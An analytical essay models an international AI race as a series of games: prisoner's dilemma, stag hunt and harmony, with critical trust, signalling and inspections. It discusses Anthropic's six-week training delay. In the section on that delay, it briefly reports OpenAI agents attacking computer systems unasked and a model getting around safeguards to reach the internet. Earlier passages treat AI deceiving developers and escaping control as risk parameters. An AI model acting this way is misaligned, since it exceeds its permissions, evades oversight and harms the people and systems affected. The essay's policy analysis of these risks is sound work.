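### When each state fears only the other's system

A government that believes its own developers are careful and its rival's are not expects to gain the full G from racing alone. If its rival races, it faces the same expected loss of pD whether or not it races too, but racing avoids the further loss of F. Racing is therefore its best choice whatever the rival does. When p is 50%, T is 10, R is 0, P is −50 and S is −70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is at every other level of danger.

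If both governments think this way, both see a prisoner's dilemma, however frightened they are. Fear of the rival's systems makes an agreement more valuable, since at 50% each would be 50 points better off if both held back. But the agreement still wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each government expects to gain 10 points by breaking it. In these games, only fear of its own systems gives a government a reason to keep an unenforced agreement.

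A government need not think its systems perfectly safe to end up here. It only has to put its own risk below G/D, which is 10% in these numbers. Suppose that both countries' systems in fact have a 30% chance of escaping and that either can ruin both states. Each government is right about its rival but puts its own risk at 8%:

| Payoff | True value | What each government believes |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | −20 | 2 |
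| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −51 | −35.6 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −50 | −50 |
| Game | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |

With accurate beliefs, neither would race. With these beliefs, both do, and each ends up at −51.

Evidence about a state's own systems therefore matters more than evidence about its rival's. A report that the rival's models deceive their developers lowers P and S but leaves T unchanged. The post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the race stays a prisoner's dilemma only while both players believe they can race and win. A state benefits from winning only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely, so the post's hope rests on concrete demonstrations that powerful models fail in ways their operators did not intend. Fishing nations can see their rivalry emptying the seas, but the flaws in an AI system are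 mostly invisible, at least to the other side. A government that wants to believe in its own developers may easily keep doing so.

### "Our system is safer"

A more modest version of this belief is that both sides' systems are dangerous but one's own is less so. The strength of this argument depends on whether a second system replaces the first system or adds to the danger.

If only the first superintelligence matters, as in the LessWrong model, a second racer changes only whose system is likely to come first. When both systems are equally risky, a state therefore always does better to join the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same thing in a model of when to deploy AGI. The cost of catastrophe, D, falls on both states whichever one deploys, so it cancels out of the decision and deters neither state, however large it is. When only the builder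 suffers the damage, a state can avoid it by waiting, so a larger D does deter deployment. Tan therefore proposes private liability for unsafe deployment, which would put part of the cost back on whoever deploys.

Now suppose the two risks differ, with p for a state's own system and q for its rival's. If both race and each is equally likely to be first, the chance of ruin is halfway between p and q. Joining the race is then worth F + (q − p)D/2 to the state. With F at 20 and D at 100, a state that puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 15% gains 25 by joining, of which 20 comes from not falling behind and 5 from the chance of replacing a more dangerous system with a safer one. At the same values, the state should let its rival win if it believes its own risk is more than 40 percentage points higher than its rival's.

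A state whose AI system is safer than its rival's has a sound reason to join a race that the rival will run regardless. It has no such reason to break a mutual halt, because a rival that has stopped has no dangerous system to replace. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20% for the state's own system and 60% for its rival's. The state's payoff is 0 if both hold back, −10 if it races alone, −40 if both race and −80 if only the rival races. It does better by racing if its rival races, but it does best if neither system is built, even though its own carries a third of the risk.

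If either system can ruin both states, the argument fails even against a rival that is racing. In Time in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting could break the ice and drown everyone, but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Sprinting carefully still adds to the risk of breaking the ice, and it helps only if it stops Bob from sprinting.

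If the safer state's system has a 5% risk of causing ruin and the more dangerous state's has a 15% risk, both states face a 15% chance of ruin when only the more dangerous one races. If the safer state joins and only the first system matters, the chance falls to 10%. If either system can cause ruin, it rises to 19.25%. A winner might also be able to stop some of the disasters that the loser's system would otherwise cause. The safer state's entry then reduces the danger only if the winner stops more than about 46% of those disasters.

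There is not much evidence on whether a winner could stop the loser from building its own superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that the race ends when one state develops superintelligence, so only the winner's level of safety matters. They acknowledge that in reality a loser might still build its own, which would change both the danger and the states' choices. A winner could prevent this by force or sabotage, but only if it were willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival and trusted its new system enough to use it for this.

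A state's own risk also depends on how much it hurries, so the p in the comparison should be the risk after a race, which may be much higher than the risk a careful developer has in mind. Roussel and colleagues model this by giving the winner a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Pausing here means putting safety ahead of speed, so a state that pauses can still win, though it is less likely to. In one of their settings with two equally capable states, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins about 32% of the time, and the overall risk of losing control drops from 15% to about 10%. Restraint can therefore be worthwhile against a racing rival even though only the winner's system matters, which is impossible in the simple table. A state that wants the safer system to win has to weigh the better odds it gets by hurrying against the safety it gives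 up.

The same uncertainty affects outsiders who want the more careful developer to win. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Some developers believe that safety takes little computing power, and others that it takes a lot. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values to find out whose computing power a government should subsidise. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, the government should subsidise the one who thinks safety takes more computing power. This rule does not hold when every developer can cause a disaster, presumably because a careless developer is still dangerous after it has lost. Even when only the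 winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely.

### Shared flaws and stolen models

The figure of p(1 − p) holds only if one system's escape makes the other's no more likely. If both systems have the same flaw, they may fail together or not at all. Conitzer takes this to the extreme in another version of the self-improvement game, in which two processes are no more dangerous than one. With r at 1.5, a player who starts a process gets −0.5 whether or not the other player does, and a player who refrains while the other starts gets −1.5. This game is a stag hunt, whereas the version in which damage adds up was a harmony game at the same level of danger.

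Conitzer gives the example of two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both enjoy candles. If the house is flammable, one candle will burn all of it down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles may as well light some too. Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this equilibrium, where both light candles, but suggests that habit could explain it. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles without harm, and they still expect each other to light candles when only large ones are for sale. He thinks the risks from AI probably fall somewhere between adding up fully and not adding up at all.

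The simple table can also cover cases between independent and identical failures. Suppose that in some share of cases the two systems must either both fail or both stay under control, and that otherwise they fail independently. The danger that a state adds by joining the race shrinks by that share. At a p of 50%, where independent systems gave harmony, a share above 20% makes the game a stag hunt again. If a state loses F only when its rival keeps control, the share must exceed 60%. Shared flaws weaken a state's reasons to stay out once its rival has started racing, but they do not affect T or R, so they never give it a reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

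*Against racing to AGI* considers the objection that if the rival is racing, most of the danger already exists, so joining adds only a little risk and makes the rival much less likely to dominate. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, and replies that such certainty is unrealistic. But joining can add a lot of risk. If each system independently has a 15% chance of causing ruin, a second racer nearly doubles the total chance, from 15% to 27.75%. Joining does add little risk if the danger is already extreme, if the systems mostly share the same flaws, or if only the first system matters, and anyone who raises the objection should be able to say which of these they believe.

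Rivals' systems probably share some flaws, because rivals read much of the same research and train their models in similar ways. They may also steal each other's models. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, most observers placed the leading AI companies at level two or three. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A stolen model starts with every flaw of the original, and a distilled one may inherit some.

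Even exact copies don't necessarily fail together, because loss of control also depends on how people deploy a system. A thief might remove safeguards or connect the copy to more of its infrastructure, and the copy could then escape where the original would not have. So the share of failures that are joint is probably well below 100% even between a model and its stolen copy, though nobody has measured it.

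Copying also reduces what a state can gain by racing. If a rival can close half of a racing state's lead by theft, G falls from 10 to 5, and the temptation to race alone ends at a p of 5% instead of 10%. F also falls if the state that has fallen behind can steal, which offsets some or all of the effect of shared flaws on its decision to join. Gan examines the limiting case, in which every company publishes its findings immediately and all of them work from a single frontier. Nobody can get ahead, and each company bears all the danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan points out that real releases fall short of this case because they are delayed and companies keep some of their research private. A thief also gets its copy late, so a state that expects to keep even a short lead still has something to gain by racing.

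Copying also makes it hard to believe that only the other side's systems are dangerous. A government that accuses its rival of stealing its models can still say that the rival will handle them more carelessly, but it cannot say that the models themselves are dangerous only abroad. The more the two countries' systems have in common, the more an accident in one is evidence about both, and the harder it is for either government to justify putting its own risk at 8% and its rival's at 30%.

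## When each state would hold back on its own

A government that believes its own systems are the main danger may not need an agreement with its rival. If a system would probably kill the people who deploy it, the government has reason enough not to deploy it, even if its rival has one too. If both governments reason this way, the game is harmony (R > T and S > P), in which each does better by holding back no matter what the other does.

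This argument has four premises. The government must see the risk, and it must bear the loss if things go wrong. Holding back must make it safer, even when the rival races. And the harm from falling behind must be smaller than the danger that holding back avoids. In the earlier table of dangers, harmony appeared only where a second racer added a lot of risk and defeat was much better than ruin.

### The case for slowing down alone

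Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that coordination need not mean a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because almost everyone knows that eating sand is against their interest. Grace argues that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. It would not stop people who are irrational or have unusual values.

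Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, with no explicit agreement between them. Governments can evidently forgo large benefits without a treaty. But a country that does no cloning has little to fear from one that does, so these cases are weak evidence about whether a government would accept falling behind in AI.

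Three simple games make the argument more precise. Each player has 10 units of wealth, and building costs 1. In the "arms race", a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance of doom if one or both players build, and if the players survive, the arms race rules apply.

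| Payoff | Arms race | Safety-or-suicide race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom passes 45%, and the stag hunt becomes harmony only at 90%. The second threshold is so high because a player who holds back alone loses all 10 units, to the rival or to the AI. Building gives that player a chance to keep them, and a second builder adds no danger. Building uses up 1 unit, so it becomes a mistake only when survival is very unlikely. The case for joint restraint is therefore much stronger in these games than the case for restraint against a rival who is already building. Grace calls the numbers made up and concludes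 only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when their incentives don't reward it, so the fact that companies and governments are racing doesn't show that they have good reason to. Chess champions could play as hard as they can in a building where every prize is for checkers, and their effort wouldn't make it a chess tournament. Grace also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or soldiers, and the haste of the other cities is no evidence about which.

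The distinction matters because people use the race to excuse putting others at risk and to dismiss talks with rivals they assume won't change course. Rivals who are racing by mistake might stop if they saw better evidence. Until they stop, they are as dangerous as rivals who are racing rationally, and a government facing them still has to compare P with S.

### Seeing the danger and bearing the loss

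Grace reported in Time that, in a 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if people built high-level machine intelligence. But someone who accepts that AI in general is dangerous may still trust their own safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it "very small". A government that believed its own developers were making those choices would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

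In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier would make no sense if it were false. Mowshowitz grants that careful practice solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Grace argues more generally that if the median researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5–10%, a responsible person should hesitate to trust their own judgement that their project is safe. This suggests that a government should ask people with no stake in a project to estimate its danger, though it doesn't show that the optimists are wrong.

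Even leaders who see the danger clearly may not count the whole loss. Grace points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. They collect much of the gain, even though everyone shares the loss. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 100, leaders who count the whole loss stop wanting to race alone once the risk passes 10%, while those who count only half of it don't stop until the risk passes 20%.

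Extinction would kill the leaders too, so this objection applies mainly to disasters that people could survive. A government can also reduce the problem without its rival's help, by making companies pay for the harm they cause or forbidding the most dangerous work. It is harder to correct the incentives of heads of government, who may gain power or prestige from a successful programme and expect to be well protected in a disaster.

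### Does restraint make a state safer?

In *Time*, Grace writes that whether a state would hold back on its own depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one side's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer adds, and how others respond. Her 2022 essay includes a spreadsheet model with several of these factors. In the model, each player divides its effort between capabilities, which help it finish first, and safety, part of which also benefits its rival.

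In Grace's main example, a player whose rival puts everything into capabilities does best to work only on safety. An unaligned system, meaning one without the goals its makers intended, has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the player also ignores safety, it has an even chance of winning. If it works only on safety, it is certain to lose, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

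In a simplified version, a state's best choice depends on how much it values a good future under its rival. Suppose a state values a good future at 100 if it wins and 95 if its rival wins, and any other future at 0. If both race, the winner has an 86% chance of producing a good future, and the state's expected payoff is about 84. If the state works only on safety, its rival wins, but with half the risk of a bad future, so the chance of a good future is 93% and the payoff is about 88. If the state values a good future under its rival at only 80, racing gives about 77 and safety work about 74, so racing is the better choice.

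The break-even value here is 86, equal to the percentage chance that an unsafe system turns out well. If the danger were 50% instead of 14%, the break-even value would be 50. The more dangerous the technology, the worse a rival can be and still be worth helping. At 14%, a state has to regard its rival's success as nearly as good as its own for helping to be worthwhile.

Grace thinks this may often be reasonable, because any humans with access to vast intelligence would probably have a similar chance of creating something close to a utopia. Her friends reply that the other side might be more foolish and make poorly considered values permanent. Governments tend to sound more like her friends, and so does Amodei, who writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

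A related objection is that the rival will use the time to get ahead. Grace attributes a version of it to the writer Scott Alexander, who worries that a campaign by people concerned about safety would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so that reckless developers would build dangerous systems first. She answers that even a year or two of delay would be valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift fast, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. But one state's restraint delays the first dangerous system only if its rival would have taken longer to build one or depended on that state's research.

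The time gained by holding back must also be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei now expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, because current models can show researchers how AI goes wrong. Grace similarly allows that a country that can delay only for a limited time might do better to wait until dangerous systems are close before using that delay.

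Some people would race even without a rival. wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and be hard to reverse. Grace finds the fear that halted research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing part of the reasoning. If both governments shared wolajacy's view, the game would be a deadlock.

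### Two cautious states can still go too fast

Even if all four premises hold, each state may be less careful than both would like. This doesn't show up in a simple choice between racing and holding back, but governments can also choose how fast to go. Suppose each state picks a speed from 0 to 10. A speed of x brings a state benefits of 10x − x²/2, so each extra unit of speed is worth less than the one before. Each unit of speed by either state also adds 4 to each state's expected harm. Neither state gains from being ahead, which makes this an unusually favourable case for self-restraint.

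A state that ignored the danger would go at 10. A state that counts the harm to itself speeds up until a little more speed is worth only 4 per unit, which happens at 6. If the two chose together, they would count the harm to both, which is 8 per unit, and go at 2. The table shows what a state gets at each speed:

| State's own speed | Rival at 2 | Rival at 6 | Rival at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −14 | −30 |
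| 6 | 10 | −6 | −22 |
| 10 | 2 | −14 | −30 |

If the states are choosing between going at 6 and going at 10, the game is harmony. Each prefers 6 whatever its rival does, so neither needs persuading to hold back. The choice between 2 and 6 is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states prefer going at 2 together, for a payoff of 2 each, to going at 6 together, for a payoff of −6 each, but a state whose rival goes at 2 can get 10 by going at 6. Two governments can therefore both be sincerely cautious and still need a treaty to get from 6 down to 2.

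The gap arises because each state ignores the danger it creates for the other, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A treaty that brought both states down from 6 to 2 would be worth 8 points to each. It would need inspections and penalties, because either state could gain 8 points by going back to 6 while the other stayed at 2. Self-interest would still limit violations, because a state that broke the treaty would return to 6, not 10.

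A state that counts only its own benefit will do too little safety research if half of that work also protects its rival, as in Grace's example. Under a treaty, the two states could share results and jointly fund some of the research. Countries without advanced AI would also be in danger, so a pace of AI development that suited both rivals could still be too fast for everyone else.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

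Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faces a choice similar to a state's and has tried slowing down by itself. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei, its chief executive, called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies and governments.

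On November 30 Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, according to the passage posted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

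This is some evidence that a developer will give something up for safety without a promise from its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them had got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up, and one commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the AI industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

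Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this indefensible, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The difference looks like the gap between how cautious a company would be alone and how cautious companies would be together, though fear of being overtaken may explain more of it than indifference to the harm others would suffer.

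Another commenter on the LessWrong post put numbers on that fear. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Stopping would make sense if the company's example or its safety research raised the competitor's chance above 80%. Amodei says Anthropic would stop, even alone, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he thinks the danger is below that level.

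The delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Its median estimate was two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research continues.

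The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland projects that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one. These delays are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

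These figures measure lost time rather than danger. Six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft, and better alignment could prevent an accident, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it is weaker evidence that the company is willing to fall behind.

A government might find it harder to go even this far. Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors then take more interest in those practices. A state gets less of this reward for caution, and no higher authority can impose a 60-day wait on its rival. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably can't do it alone. He would still have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly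 to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

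## How much trust a stag hunt requires

In a stag hunt, a government that would not hold back alone may do so if it expects its rival to. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. People who call the AI race a stag hunt usually mean it as good news, but which equilibrium the states reach depends on how much they trust each other and how much trust they need, given the payoffs.

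### Critical trust

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability h. If the state holds back too, it can expect hR + (1 − h)S. If it races, it can expect hT + (1 − h)P. Holding back is the better choice when h is greater than

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

This threshold is the critical trust. P − S is what a state loses by holding back against a rival that races, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that holds back. The formula gives very different answers for three of the stag hunts above:

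| Stag hunt | P − S | R − T | Critical trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's table | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| RAND model with c = 30 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Either system can ruin both, p = 15% | 7.25 | 5 | 59% |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival is almost eight times as likely to race as to hold back. In the other two games, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is clearly more likely to hold back than to race.

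Critical trust peaks at 100% where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt, because R equals T there. In the RAND example, critical trust is 20 divided by c, the shared cost of acceleration, so it falls from 95% when c is 21 to 50% when c is 40 and 20% when c is 100. A government that thinks c is barely high enough to make the game a stag hunt therefore still needs to be almost certain that its rival will cooperate.

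Katzke and Futerman argue that the critical level of trust falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, and that the gap is very wide for superintelligence. The first claim is true if the gap widens because racing has become more dangerous, but not if it widens because defeat has become worse. In the LessWrong model with p at 20%, raising F from 10 to 100 widens the gap between R and P from 18 to 54, but also raises critical trust from 44% to 81%.

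Their own assumptions also imply a higher figure than their table gives. In the LessWrong model, a state that cares only about survival has a G of zero and an F equal to D, so critical trust becomes (1 − p)/(1 + p). If p is the chance that a race ends in any kind of ruin, including war, critical trust is 82% when p is 10% and 33% when p is 50%. It falls to 11% only when p reaches 80%.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

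In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium is payoff-dominant over another if it gives every player more. In a stag hunt, joint restraint is always payoff-dominant. Risk dominance accounts for how much each player would lose by guessing wrong about the other. When both players face the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one a player would make if it thought the other was equally likely to race or show restraint. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant when critical trust is below 50%, and racing is risk-dominant when it is above 50%. Restraint meets both standards in Katzke and Futerman's table, but in the other two games racing is risk-dominant.

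Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but recognised that the justification was questionable. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates the difficulty with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both be better off accepting, but you would need to be at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. They also cite experiments in which players often failed to reach the better equilibrium.

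### How a small doubt spreads

Two governments can both know they are in a stag hunt and still race, because each is slightly unsure how the other sees the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error. It shows that as the errors shrink towards zero, step-by-step reasoning forces two players with two choices each to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

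In the RAND example, suppose c is really 30 and each government makes its own estimate, which may be up to 1 too high or too low. All errors in that range are equally likely, and neither government has reason beforehand to expect one value of c over another.

1. A government whose estimate is below 20 thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.
2. A government whose estimate is 21 thinks it is in a stag hunt, but it needs 95% trust. There is a one in eight chance that its rival's estimate is below 20, in which case the rival races. The government can be at most 87.5% sure of its rival, so it races too.
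3. A government whose estimate is 22 can work this out. It needs 91% trust, and there is a one in eight chance that its rival's estimate is below 21. It also races.
4. The steps then get shorter, but they continue. A government at the edge of the range where racing is already certain thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above it. It can be at most 50% sure of its rival, so it races as long as critical trust is above 50%, which is until c reaches about 40.

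With c at 30, both governments race, even though each is certain that the game is a stag hunt and that its rival knows this. Each is unsure what its rival thinks it believes, and so on through a chain of reasoning about each other's beliefs. More accurate estimates do not help, because smaller errors only add steps to that chain.

This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that two states might establish trust simply by showing each other that they are rational, since a rational state would have no reason to break the agreement. Both governments in the example are perfectly rational and know that the other is, yet they race because each can follow the other's reasoning.

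Real governments do not reason through dozens of rounds, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau's hunters, who gave no thought even to the next day, were far less rational than the players in their model. Doubt spreads when all the hunters are estimating how many hares are in the same forest, because one hunter's high estimate suggests that the others' are high too. It need not spread if each hunter may come across a hare by chance, independently of the others. With independent doubts of this kind, both states in the RAND example could keep holding back as long as each saw less than a one-in-three chance that the other had some private temptation, such as an ailing leader in a hurry. Uncertainty about the danger of AI is more like uncertainty about the number of hares, because both governments are estimating much the same thing.

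Shared information can also stop doubt from spreading. Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Global Games*, show that both equilibria can survive if the players' shared information is precise enough compared with their private estimates. Test results that both governments can see and believe might therefore encourage restraint more than better secret intelligence would.

### When only one side sees a stag hunt

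Governments' estimates of the danger may differ by far more than a small error. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits identically and leave differing perceptions to future work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse how conflict can arise from uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities and, separately, from uncertainty about what the rival believes.

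In the earlier LessWrong example, a government that put p at 20% raced because it knew that its rival, which put p at 5%, would race. The more worried government should race only if it cannot change its rival's choice.

The more worried government has good reason to try to get its rival to hold back, because both governments prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The rival would gain 5 by racing even if it were certain that the worried government was holding back, so reassurance will not work. A penalty worth more than 5 would remove the temptation, if the worried government could detect violations and impose it. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate of its own risk above 10% would also remove it. The worried government should therefore offer a treaty with penalties and share what it knows about how AI systems fail.

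The worried government often will not know what its rival believes. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is just as worried, and a 70% chance that a worried rival would trust it enough to hold back. If an unworried rival would certainly race, the chance that the rival holds back is 42%. That is below the game's critical trust of 44%, so the government races, even though it thinks both sides probably see the game as a stag hunt.

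### What words and actions reveal

AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, and in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) asks whether the two countries can build confidence in each other. Promises alone reveal little about intentions, because in all these games a state benefits when its rival holds back, whether or not it plans to hold back itself. In the RAND example with c at 10, a state that plans to race gets 70 if its rival believes its promise and 50 if both race, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. Warnings about the danger are also ambiguous, because a government might issue them to slow its rival down.

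Talks can still help by establishing what each side would count as racing, which matters if both already want to hold back. Each side can also use them to share evidence that the other can check for itself.

Actions can reveal more if they require a sacrifice. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard model of these costly signals, in which a trustworthy state makes a sacrifice that an untrustworthy one would not find worthwhile. In the RAND example, a state that plans to race gains 20 by persuading its rival to hold back, because it gets T instead of P. An honest state gains c, because it gets R instead of P. Suppose a sacrifice is sure to convince the rival. If c is 30 for the honest state, a sacrifice of between 20 and 30 is worthwhile only for that state. If c is 21, the sacrifice has to be between 20 and 21, which leaves almost no room for error.

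Scholars disagree about how often states can find a suitable signal. Some argue that states must always assume the worst about each other. Others argue that well-meaning states should be able to find signals that are risky enough to be believed but safe enough to send. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is encouraging, but players in a laboratory have much less to lose than governments do.

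For AI, a convincing signal would have to reduce a state's own chance of winning. Stopping its largest training run for months, in a way its rival could verify, might be enough. An untrustworthy developer would lose little by copying Anthropic's six-week delay, which probably postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Even a good signal shows only what a government wants now. A new leader, or new evidence that the systems are safe, could change its preferences from those of a stag hunt back to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

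### How good inspections must be

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the AI race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries can reach a workable agreement without trusting each other if the agreement includes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. On this view, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Critical trust measures that kind of confidence. A state that thinks its rival's leaders are liars can still have this confidence because it has seen inside the rival's data centres.

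Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect", because critical trust is always below certainty. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Inspectors then visit and find nothing. If they never make false accusations, the state's trust should rise as follows:

| Chance that inspectors catch a racing rival | Trust after a clean inspection |
|---|---|
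| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

In the RAND example with c at 30, inspectors who miss half of all violations would raise the state's trust exactly to the threshold for holding back. Inspectors who miss four fifths would leave its trust below the threshold, both in that example and in the game where either system can ruin both states. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the state would have held back without any inspection.

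A state's initial trust in its rival matters as much as the inspectors' skill. If a state starts with only 20% trust, inspectors must catch seven out of eight violations for a clean inspection to raise that trust to 67%. Verification therefore need not be perfect, but how reliable it must be depends on how suspicious the states are and how much they fear defeat. Inspections also raise a suspicious state's initial trust by deterring cheating, provided they uncover violations in time for the other side to respond.

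### Inspections that reveal too much

If imperfect inspections can be enough, it is puzzling that states so rarely agree to arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help the other side attack it or get ahead in an arms race. In the paper's model, if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, the two sides can always reach a deal without perfect monitoring. If every useful inspection also exposes important secrets, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

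In their starkest example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad arms limits because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

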